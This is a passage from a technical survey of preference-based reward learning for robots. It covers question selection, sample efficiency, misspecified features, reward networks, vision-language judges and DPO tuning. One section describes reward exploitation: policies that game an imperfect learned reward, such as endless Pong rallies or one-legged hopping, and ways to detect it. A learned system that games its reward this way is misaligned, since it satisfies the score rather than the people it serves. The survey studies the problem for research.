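| Feature difference ψ | Belief in (1, 0) after answer A | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| (1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| (5, −5) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the highest possible score, even the first, whose two movements have identical features. That question halves the unscaled probability of every weight vector, so rescaling restores the original belief. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that identical options are always a best choice under volume removal. The table averages the probabilities before squaring them, as their sampling formula does, although one line of the proof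 squares them first. They conclude that the rule works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck before it finds the useless question.

Even when the options differ, volume removal can produce questions that people struggle to answer. If a robot needs to know how fast to move, up to 10 metres per second, the question may be whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The answer would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

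Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated environments. In all four, simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain. In the driving task, they averaged 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.3 with volume removal. Real users then answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Fifteen people took part in the driving and ball-tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

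An "about equal" button also helps. In the version of the model that Bıyık and colleagues tested, two options with the same reward get this answer 46% of the time, so identical movements no longer have the highest volume-removal score. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that the button greatly improved volume removal, but the robot still learned faster with information gain. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) adopted information gain for this reason. Both rules take about the same computation, so a new project has little reason to choose volume removal.

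### How the number of questions grows

An answer of A or B provides at most one bit, so if the designer wants to distinguish ten levels of each weight, the number of possible weight vectors sets a minimum on how many questions are needed.

| Feature weights | Possible weight vectors | Questions at 1 bit each | Questions at 0.5 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 17 | 34 |
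| 10 | 10 billion | 34 | 67 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 67 | 133 |

Each added feature multiplies the number of possible weight vectors, but the minimum number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of features. Fifteen perfect answers could therefore settle four weights at this precision, but not five. Real answers are noisy, and questions usually become less informative as the robot learns. In the two-weight example, asking the (5, −5) question again would add only about 0.04 bits.

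In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) looked at the computing time between questions. They represent the belief with 1,000 sampled weight vectors and choose from 500,000 pairs of movements. Scoring every pair takes 500 million weighted sums, or 5 billion multiplications with ten features. For a fixed number of samples, the number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of features. More features may also require more samples, since 1,000 points cover a ten-dimensional belief much more thinly than a three-dimensional one.

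To avoid making people wait, the robot chooses ten questions at once. One method starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two that are most alike, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. The robot searches only once for every ten answers, but it can't use the first answer to improve the second question. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weaker. To remove 90% as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, the robot may need 23 times as many questions in the worst case, compared with 2.3 times if it chooses them one by one.

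Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends adding them to the robot's belief first, so that it can then ask about whatever they left uncertain. However, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier methods that combined sources of feedback needed either advance information about the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory, which is hard to do while someone is holding the robot's arm.

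### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and have the robot stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its cost. If every question costs 0.1 bits, the robot in the two-weight example would ask the (5, −5) question once and then stop. Their proof that this rule is optimal applies only when the goal is to maximize total information minus total cost. The designer still has to decide how many bits a person's time is worth.

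Learning more about θ also doesn't always improve the robot's behaviour. If the fastest route is also the one that keeps furthest from the person, the robot will take it under either set of weights, and learning which set is right doesn't help the person. *APReL* (2021), a software library for comparison queries, therefore also includes a rule that chooses questions by regret, for designers who care about finding the best behaviour. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, described earlier, takes the same approach. This approach seems the better default for a robot with one job. Information gain makes more sense if the robot will reuse the weights in tasks not yet specified.

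### Sampling rewards without planning each time

A weighted sum of a few features may be too simple to describe what someone wants. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Another option is to give every state and action its own reward, but this makes the belief much larger.

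MCMC can sample such a belief, but the likelihood of a demonstration depends on Q-values. The original Bayesian method, PolicyWalk, proposes a reward, solves the whole planning problem to get Q, and then decides whether to accept the proposal. It may have to do this thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and works out the reward that would produce them:

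$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a state whose best Q-value is 4, then with γ = 0.9 its reward must be 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. Calculating the reward this way takes a subtraction instead of a planning run. Converting the prior over rewards into one over Q-values also requires a correction factor, but Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference.

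They also replaced PolicyWalk's random jumps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the probability to propose distant samples that are still likely. They measured the seconds needed for each effective sample, meaning one that is worth as much as an independent draw:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
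| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take about 68 hours to draw 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. The better sampler makes PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and working backwards from Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that estimates Q. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It came close to expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an earlier method that keeps only one estimate of Q. Keeping only one estimate makes AVRIL overconfident. In a small grid where the true rewards were 10 for the goal and −30 for an obstacle, it assigned both values an extremely low probability. But ValueWalk took two to 19 hours to train, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

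ValueWalk isn't yet practical for learning from a person standing next to a robot arm. It has to consider many actions in each state, and an arm with seven joints and ten torque levels per joint has ten million. Bajgar and colleagues leave high-dimensional actions to future work. ValueWalk also doesn't apply directly to a reward with three feature weights, because most sets of Q-values imply rewards that no three weights could produce. Its most immediate use is for checking faster methods. A designer can run it overnight on a small version of the task to see whether a faster method produces a belief that is too narrow or has the wrong shape.

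### When an important feature is missing

All the methods that learn feature weights assume that the designer has included every feature the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a person pushes an arm away from herself, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height above the table, so the robot concludes that she cares about that height. Updating one feature at a time doesn't solve this, because the robot still has to pick one of the features it knows.

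More data can make the error worse, as it can when a goal is missing from a list. Suppose the person in the two-weight example picks A because it stays farther from her, which neither weight describes. After the (5, −5) question, the robot is 99% sure of weights that have nothing to do with her reason.

Bobu and colleagues noticed that such a push looks inefficient to the robot. If she had wanted to change the height, she could have done it with less effort. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) turns this into an estimate of β, the constant that expresses how closely her actions fit the model:

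$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here u_H is her push, u*_H is the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is a constant. Suppose she pushes with a force of 4. If the efficient push has a force of 3.9, the squares differ by 0.79. If it has a force of only 1, they differ by 15, and the estimate of β is 19 times lower.

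The robot learns which values of β are typical of pushes that concern known features, and which are typical of pushes that don't, from examples of both. It then multiplies the usual change in the weights by the estimated probability that the push concerned a known feature. At a probability of 0.1, the weights move a tenth as far. The same idea works for comparisons. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the misleading answer above would raise the belief to only 62%.

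Lowering confidence limits the damage, but it doesn't tell the robot what the person wants. If she pushes the arm away, the robot learns almost nothing and moves close to her again. The robot may also assign a low β to a clumsy person who cares only about known features, and then it learns too little from her. One way to tell these cases apart is to check whether the pushes that the known features can't explain keep pointing the same way. If they do, a feature is probably missing, since random errors should point in different directions.

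The designer then has to add the feature. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot, described earlier, can extend its list of goals with suggestions from a language model, but a robot arm also needs a way to measure each new feature. To act on "stay away from my face", it has to measure its distance from the person's face at every point of a planned path. If nobody can write the measurement by hand, a neural network may have to learn it from examples.

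## Learning rewards from images with few human answers

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that learned from recordings of many operators to pick up a bag of chips. The arm often squeezes the middle of the bag, but the user wants it to hold the edges so the chips stay whole.

Nobody has a formula for telling from camera images that a robot is about to crush the chips. Even a small colour image of 100 × 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, none of which means much by itself. Instead of listing features, the designer can fit a neural network to the person's answers and have it compute the reward directly from what the robot observes. The network has far more weights than anyone could determine by asking questions, so much of the research is on how to learn from few answers.

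### Fitting a reward network to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the basic method. It uses comparison queries between clips of the robot that last one or two seconds. The person can also call the two clips equal or say that she can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The network r̂ assigns a reward to every step, and the predicted probability that she prefers the first clip is

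$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the logistic model from the previous section, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of the network's outputs in place of weighted feature totals. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

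where μ₁ is 1 if she chose the first clip, μ₂ is 1 if she chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. If the rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the network predicts the first with a probability of 73%. The answer then adds 0.31 to the loss if she agrees and 1.31 if she doesn't.

People also make mistakes. If the network predicts a 99.99% chance that a person will prefer the first clip and she picks the second, that one answer adds 9.2 to the loss, as much as 30 ordinary answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the 9.2 to 3.0.

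Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the network predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to the person.
3. Supervised learning refits the network to all her answers so far.

Here the robot keeps only a current best guess of θ, not a belief over its possible values. To estimate uncertainty roughly, Christiano and colleagues train three networks on different random samples of the answers and ask about the pairs for which the networks' predictions differ most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

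With 700 human answers per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. However, each task was run only once, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of them. The method was also tested on seven Atari games, using 5,500 answers for each, with mixed results. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but never got past the first level of another game.

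### What an answer costs

The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. For one Atari game, that makes

$$5{,}500 \times 3 \text{ to } 5 \text{ seconds} = 4.6 \text{ to } 7.6 \text{ hours}$$

Christiano and colleagues estimate that a person would spend about five hours answering, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. A simulated robot task needs only 35 to 58 minutes of answers.

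Each answer takes much longer to collect with a real robot, so a method that is practical in simulation can be too slow on hardware. Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. If that was an eight-hour day, each ranking took 2.4 minutes, roughly 30 to 50 times as long as a contractor's answer about a simulation. At that pace, 5,500 answers would take more than five working weeks.

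### Reusing old experience and exploring first

Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because the reward keeps changing as answers come in. These algorithms need a lot of experience, and the person has to supervise throughout. Algorithms that keep old experience in a buffer need less, but the stored rewards go out of date. For example, the network might have given a step a reward of 0.8 last week because the gripper was near a door handle. If new answers have since lowered it to 0.1, the policy is still learning from the stored 0.8.

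*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps its stored rewards up to date by recomputing all of them each time the reward network changes. This requires only computing time, not new behaviour or more human answers.

They also delay the first question. An untrained robot moves at random, so a person has little basis for preferring one clip to another. The robot therefore spends its first 10,000 steps looking for unfamiliar states, which makes the first clips the person sees more varied. Its only reward in this phase is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states in its buffer, so it gets more reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.

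On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt with a newer algorithm, did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. A script gave all these answers by comparing true rewards, so they contained no mistakes. In a smaller trial, the PEBBLE researchers gave 50 answers themselves to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Both teams judged the backflip by watching it, so the comparison is loose.

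Handling objects proved much harder. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE needed 25,000 scripted answers to learn to open a drawer. A person taking four seconds per answer would need about 28 hours to give that many.

### Starting from other tasks

A network that can already tell an open window from a closed one should need fewer answers about doors. Hejna and Sadigh pretrain the reward network on other tasks with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). If w stands for the network's weights and Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, pretraining minimises

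$$\sum_i L\big(w - \alpha \nabla L(w, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

The expression in the brackets is what the weights become after one small step of training on task i. Minimising the objective gives a network that becomes good at a task after a little training, rather than one that is already good at a particular task. After each batch of answers about a new task, the program returns to the pretrained weights and refits them to all the answers so far. A version that continued from its latest weights performed worse.

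Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten simulated manipulation tasks and tested on six others. They allowed 200 scripted answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for a sweeping task. These budgets are a twentieth of the largest ones used for PEBBLE. The policies reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few answers.

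The saving depends on a large supply of earlier data. The ten tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. People would need about 1,700 hours to give that many answers at four seconds each. A script could give them only because the earlier tasks had rewards written in code. If the earlier tasks have policies but no coded rewards, Hejna and Sadigh suggest counting the behaviour of a task's own policy as better than the behaviour of other tasks' policies.

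An expert user then trained policies with 64 answers for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The door task took about an hour, including the wait for policies to train. Questions chosen because the networks disagreed on them often showed two clips that looked identical, so Hejna and Sadigh added a skip button and chose half of the questions at random instead. In a simpler simulated reaching task with four users, the method kept working as long as at least about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

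In a test on a real arm, their method did better than PEBBLE on every goal, but its average result fell short of the paper's definition of success on all four. They trained the policies in simulation with scripted answers, and the arm then had to reach a point or push a block to one. It ended an average of about 6 cm from the target on the two reaching goals, and 6 and 19 cm on the two pushing goals. The appendix defines success as 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

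### Finding out what the person looks at

In those experiments, the reward network received positions and joint angles instead of images. An image also shows the table, the lighting and the robot's own arm. With few answers, the network can easily base its reward on one of these because it happened to correlate with the better clips.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, treat this as a mismatch between two representations. The person's representation φ_H holds the parts of a scene that matter to her, and the robot's representation φ_R is whatever its network extracts from its sensors. They measure the alignment of the two as

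$$A(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \big\|F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\big\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term measures how well a simple linear map F can recover her representation from the robot's. The second penalizes each number in the robot's representation. Suppose she cares about where the gripper holds the bag and how far the bag tilts. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per number, a robot that stores exactly those two numbers scores −0.02. A robot that stores 512 numbers that let a linear map recover the same two scores −5.12. Its penalty is larger because the other 510 could mislead it. A robot that stores only the tilt gets a small penalty, but F can't recover the grip position.

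Nobody can read φ_H directly, so a designer has to estimate it from answers. Tian and colleagues have the person put three videos in order of preference. They then adjust the image network so that the second-best video j lies closer to the best one, i, than the worst one, k, does:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which pairs the frames of two videos so that the average difference between paired frames is as small as possible. Suppose each video has two frames. The first frames differ by 0.1 and the second frames by 0.2, while the crossed pairs differ by 0.9 and 0.8. Pairing the frames in order gives an average difference of 0.15 and crossing them gives 0.85, so the distance is 0.15. The paper's formula for d has an extra minus sign, which would make unlike videos count as close. Once the network is trained, a new movement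 gets a higher reward the more closely its frames match those of a video the person likes.

The answers have less to do here than in a full reward network. Tian and colleagues start with ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and train only its last layer, which has about 16,000 weights. In a simulation of an arm that should push objects together to a goal, success rose with the number of rankings as follows:

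| Rankings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 45% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 150 | about 70% |

Training with the true reward also gave about 70%. An ordinary reward network trained on the same 150 rankings reached at most about 10%, as did rewards built on other pretrained image networks. Heat maps showed that the ordinary network relied on the robot's arm and the background, while the aligned network relied on the objects, the point of contact and the goal.

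In some respects, these figures make the method look better than it is. A script gave the rankings instead of people. The reward also needed ten expert demonstrations for comparison, and the policy received exact positions, so only the reward relied on images. Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, so a movement played backwards would get the same total reward. That doesn't matter for finding a safe grip, but it does for a task like opening a jar and then closing it.

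Tian and colleagues then tested three tasks on a real robot arm: grasping the chip bag, picking up a cup and putting a fork into a bowl. They built the reward from 20 human rankings, used it to rank many more movements automatically, and trained the policy on those. They report that this needed a fifth of the human data.

*SIRL* (2023) asks people which movements are similar instead of which they prefer, and uses the answers to learn a representation. In its example, an arm carries a cup near a laptop. Movements that keep away from the laptop and hold the cup on its side end up close together in the representation, even if they follow different paths. The designer can then use the same representation to learn each new reward from a few preference answers, which makes sense if the robot will do many tasks for her.

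Of the experiments so far, few combine real images with real people:

| Study | Task | Reward computed from | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | simulated robots | positions and velocities | 700 | mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | images | 5,500 | contractors |
| Lee and colleagues | simulated walking and running | positions and velocities | 400–1,400 | script |
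| Hejna and Sadigh | simulated manipulation | positions | 200–2,500 | script |
| Hejna and Sadigh | closing a window or door | positions | 64–100 | one expert |
| Tian and colleagues | simulated pushing | images | 25–150 rankings | script |
| Tian and colleagues | real arm, three tasks | images | 20 rankings | people |

### Vision-language models as judges

Most recent work needs even fewer human answers because it sends the questions to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. The designer describes the task in a sentence, and the model rates how well the images match that description.

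Earlier systems computed a similarity score between an image and a sentence and used it as the reward. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes such scores as noisy, inconsistent, and very dependent on the sentence's wording and on how closely the images resemble the model's training data. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) instead has a vision-language model compare pairs of images. The model is first prompted to describe both images and compare how well each achieves the goal, then is given its own description and prompted for a label. The rest of the method follows the loop of Christiano and colleagues, with the model answering the comparison queries in place of a person.

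Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent scores, but that choice can be reconsidered when a program gives the answers. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks the model to rate single clips instead, and reports that ratings make better use of the model than comparisons do, both in simulation and in manipulation with a real robot. The 2025 paper on learning without reward modelling drops the reward network and trains the policy directly on the model's preferences.

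*RoboReward* (2026) takes the latest step by training a model specifically to judge robots. It also provides a training set and a benchmark of real-robot recordings whose labels people have checked. Its 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate of 22, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. Higher accuracy on the benchmark led to better policies in simulation and on real robots, so a designer can use the benchmark to choose a judge before training a policy. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to generate rewards while the robot practises, and shows examples of this correcting specific faults in a real robot's behaviour.

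*RoboReward* also found that general-purpose models are much less reliable on some robots and scenes than on others, and that even small mistakes in the reward can noticeably affect training. For example, suppose a beginner policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge recognises every success but also passes 2% of the failures. The judge then passes 10 real successes and about 20 false ones, so about two thirds of the attempts the policy learns to repeat are failures, even though the judge was right 98% of the time.

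A model that judges task success well may still miss what a particular user wants. If she can write "hold the bag by its edges", a vision-language model can apply the instruction to thousands of clips. If she can't put her wish into words, the model has only the task description to go by, and it may count a bag picked up by the middle as a success. In a similar failure reported by Tian and colleagues, a reward based on progress towards the goal gave high scores to a simulated robot that pushed objects through a zone the user wanted it to avoid. Vision-language models can replace most of the human answers about whether a task is done, but not the answers about how the user prefers it done.

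### Tuning a robot foundation model

Many current robots start from a foundation model, a large network trained on recordings from many tasks. This is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model can already pick up the bag, so the person's answers only have to change how it does so.

Tian and colleagues make this change with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward network for training the policy. In its standard form, DPO compares the new policy π with the original π₀ and maximises the probability

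$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid o) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid o)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid o)} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid o)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid o)}\right)$$

Here a⁺ is the preferred movement, a⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function. With α = 1, a policy that is twice as likely as the original policy to choose the edge grip and half as likely to choose the middle grip scores σ(log 4) = 0.8. The original policy scores 0.5 on every pair.

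The comparisons can also come from the person's interventions. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), an operator takes over when the robot is about to do something wrong. The program then returns to the state where the takeover began, has the robot's policy generate the movement it would have made, and counts the human movement as better. Both movements start from the same state, which avoids a problem in the older method, where a person may prefer one clip because the robot started nearer the goal.

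*PreferenceFlow* leaves the foundation model unchanged, because retraining all of it takes a lot of computation and may damage other skills. The model generates a movement by starting from random numbers and shifting them step by step towards a sensible action. At each step, *PreferenceFlow* estimates the finished action, works out which change would raise its preference score, and adds a push in that direction. The designer can remove the push at any time to restore the original robot. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) also learns from human help during use, but it retrains the model and tests only models that produce actions one piece at a time.

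In these papers, "preference" doesn't always mean a user's preference. *VISTA* (2026) uses preferences about following a track to make a vision-language-action model rely more on its images. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) learns from ranked trajectories so that the model's words match the robot's actions. Neither learns how a particular person wants objects handled. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised manipulation, is closer to that problem.

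*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that plans chores with a large language model. The robot learns from direct instructions and from the adjustments people make around the house, whether or not they mean them as feedback. It adds this feedback to the model's input instead of changing the model's weights, so one adjustment can affect the next plan. The plans also have to respect physical constraints. The method chooses which chores to do and in what order, so it complements a learned reward for the movement itself.

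### When the policy exploits the reward

A reward network is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips people have judged, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour the network scores highest, including behaviour it overrates by mistake. Suppose 1,000 possible behaviours are all equally worthless, and the network's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The network will overrate the highest-scoring behaviour by about 3.2, and this error grows as the search covers more behaviours.

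When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The network had learned only part of the reward from the early clips. Asking throughout training lets the person correct such behaviour as it appears, so a designer should save some questions for later.

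Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker trained with a standard reward got the maximum score while hopping on one leg. When they replaced that reward with one learned from 200 of their own answers, it walked on both legs. But people can correct only what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large motor forces from their tasks because those forces don't show in a video. On a real arm, a policy could look good to every viewer and still wear out the motors, so the designer should keep a hand-written penalty for anything the video doesn't show.

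In Pong, the problem was visible in the score, but a household robot has no score. The first sign is usually that the predicted reward keeps rising while the person sees no improvement. The designer can check by showing her new pairs of clips, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. If the network predicts that she will prefer the current policy in 95% of the pairs but she prefers it in only 28 out of 50 (56%), the policy is exploiting the network, since chance would move her result by only about seven percentage points.

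A harder test is to freeze the reward network and use it to train a new policy from scratch. The network was trained only on states the first policy visited on its way to success, and a new policy will visit different ones. If the new policy gets stuck or learns odd behavior, the network had learned less about the task than the first result suggested.

### What the robot loses when the person becomes an annotator

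Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. In 2020, Shah and colleagues examined the drawbacks of that restriction. In reward learning, one part of the system learns the reward and another part acts on it. The acting part treats the current reward as settled, so it never takes later feedback into account when choosing an action. In an assistance game, a single policy handles both learning and acting.

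One loss is the ability to ask only relevant questions. Suppose a robot that puts away shopping finds a torn bag on one trip in 50, and people disagree about whether to throw such a bag away. A reward learner has to settle this and every other rare case in advance, or guess when one comes up. An assistant can wait until it finds a torn bag to ask, so it never has to interrupt the user about torn bags if none tear.

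The robot also loses the ability to act before it is certain. If the user might want the chips in a bowl or in the cupboard, an assistant can carry the bag into the kitchen, which both plans require, and leave the choice until she comes home. A reward learner can also average over its uncertainty, but it plans as though the average were final, so it assigns no extra value to keeping both options open.

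Finally, the reward network learns only from the person's answers about clips, so her ordinary actions no longer count as evidence. If she takes a bowl out of the cupboard, an assistant that learns from her actions can infer that she wants the chips in it, but the reward network can't use this evidence.

One argument for reward learning is that it already works on robots for which nobody has solved the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Their Minecraft assistant receives the exact contents of every cell and was trained for millions of steps with a simulated person. A robot arm has only camera images of the chip bag, and nobody has a simulated user who reacts to a crushed bag as the real user would. Annotation avoids both difficulties because the person only has to watch and choose.

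The two approaches are also less separate in practice than in the theory. *PreferenceFlow* learns from takeovers that the operator would have made anyway, and the household robot of Li and colleagues learns from changes people make for their own reasons. Both recover some of the evidence in ordinary actions without solving a game. Neither gives the robot a reason to wait, or to ask at the right moment, so a designer who needs that behaviour still has to write a rule for it by hand or have the robot plan with an explicit belief.

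## Letting the person learn what the robot is pursuing

A passenger who wants to know whether a self-driving car is about to brake or overtake has to infer an objective that the designers fixed in advance. Someone teaching a household robot needs to know what it has misunderstood before she can correct it, so she has to follow its current estimate of θ, which changes every time she acts. A robot can make either task easier through its choice of actions, examples and explanations, but planning that help requires a model of what the person believes about the robot.

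### Beliefs about beliefs

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person can calculate the robot's belief exactly because she knows its prior and sees everything it sees. Real users don't know which prior or which β the designer chose, so they can only judge which beliefs the robot is more likely to hold. To predict how such a user will teach, the robot has to estimate how likely she thinks each of its possible beliefs is.

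This gets expensive quickly. If the robot stores probabilities in steps of 0.1, a belief over n goals is one way of sharing ten tenths among them, and the number of ways is

$$\binom{10 + n - 1}{n - 1}$$

With three goals, there are 66 possible beliefs, and with five there are 1,001. A belief about the robot's belief assigns a probability to each possible belief. These probabilities add up to one, so the last one follows from the others.

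| Goals | Free numbers in the robot's belief | Possible beliefs | Free numbers in a belief about that belief | Possible values of that second belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 66 | 65 | about 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 4 | 1,001 | 1,000 | about 3 × 10²³ |

The last column again uses steps of 0.1. With a third level, the robot would need about 800 billion numbers even for three goals, which is why nobody adds that level by listing everything.

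*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes the general model, the interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes models of the other agents. Those models can contain further models of agents, and the resulting behaviour can't be computed if this nesting never ends, so the framework limits it to a chosen level. A level-0 belief covers only the physical state, a level-1 belief also covers the other agent's possible level-0 models, and so on. The designer solves the lowest level first and uses the predicted actions to turn the next level into an ordinary POMDP.

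*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) offers a version that needs less computation, for settings where both agents can see the state. Its level-0 agent treats the other agent as random noise, and each higher level assumes that the other agent reasons at the levels below. Once the program has predicted the other agent's behaviour, planning time grows only linearly with the horizon.

Researchers usually stop after one or two levels of reasoning, partly because people don't seem to reason much further either. The drawback is that a robot misreads anyone who reasons at a different level from the one it assumes, as Milli and Dragan found when they paired a pragmatic robot with literal people.

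### Choosing examples that reveal an objective

Watching a robot often teaches people little about its objective. On an empty road, a car keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit no matter how it weighs safety against speed. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a program that chooses which situations to show people.

The method is IRL with the roles reversed. The car has fixed weights θ* on five features, including its distance from other cars. The person starts with a prior over these weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each example.

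The program chooses from 21,216 highway situations. It repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of θ*, and stops after ten examples or when another would no longer help.

The choice depends on the likelihood P(ξ | θ), the model of how she judges an example trajectory ξ. An exact learner rules out any θ under which the trajectory isn't optimal. One example from the right situation is enough for her, because every wrong θ would have produced an at least slightly different trajectory there. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modelled less precise learners.

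Suppose the car leaves a gap of 2 metres, and three candidate objectives would have left gaps of 2, 2.1 and 4 metres. An exact learner keeps only the 2-metre candidate. A learner who overlooks differences of less than half a metre also keeps the 2.1-metre one. A learner who lowers each candidate's probability by a factor of e⁻ᵈ, where d is the difference in metres, ends up with 49%, 44% and 7%. The models could also compare paths by their reward or by whether the car used the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car.

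Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After the examples, participants saw six new situations, and in each they picked which of four trajectories matched the car's style and rated their confidence. The model that eliminates candidates by path distance produced the best results. Its examples worked significantly better than those for an exact learner (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues had picked it as the best of five models using the same data, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Its examples did not work significantly better than a sequence of random situations (p = 0.23).

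Participants' mistakes are more useful to a designer. Those who saw the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to conclude that it always merges ahead. In situations that called for the strategy they hadn't seen, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then made the program include every strategy and tested this on another 53 people, again after an attention check. Full coverage with the path-distance model beat the random sequence (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but full coverage with random examples did not (p = 0.159).

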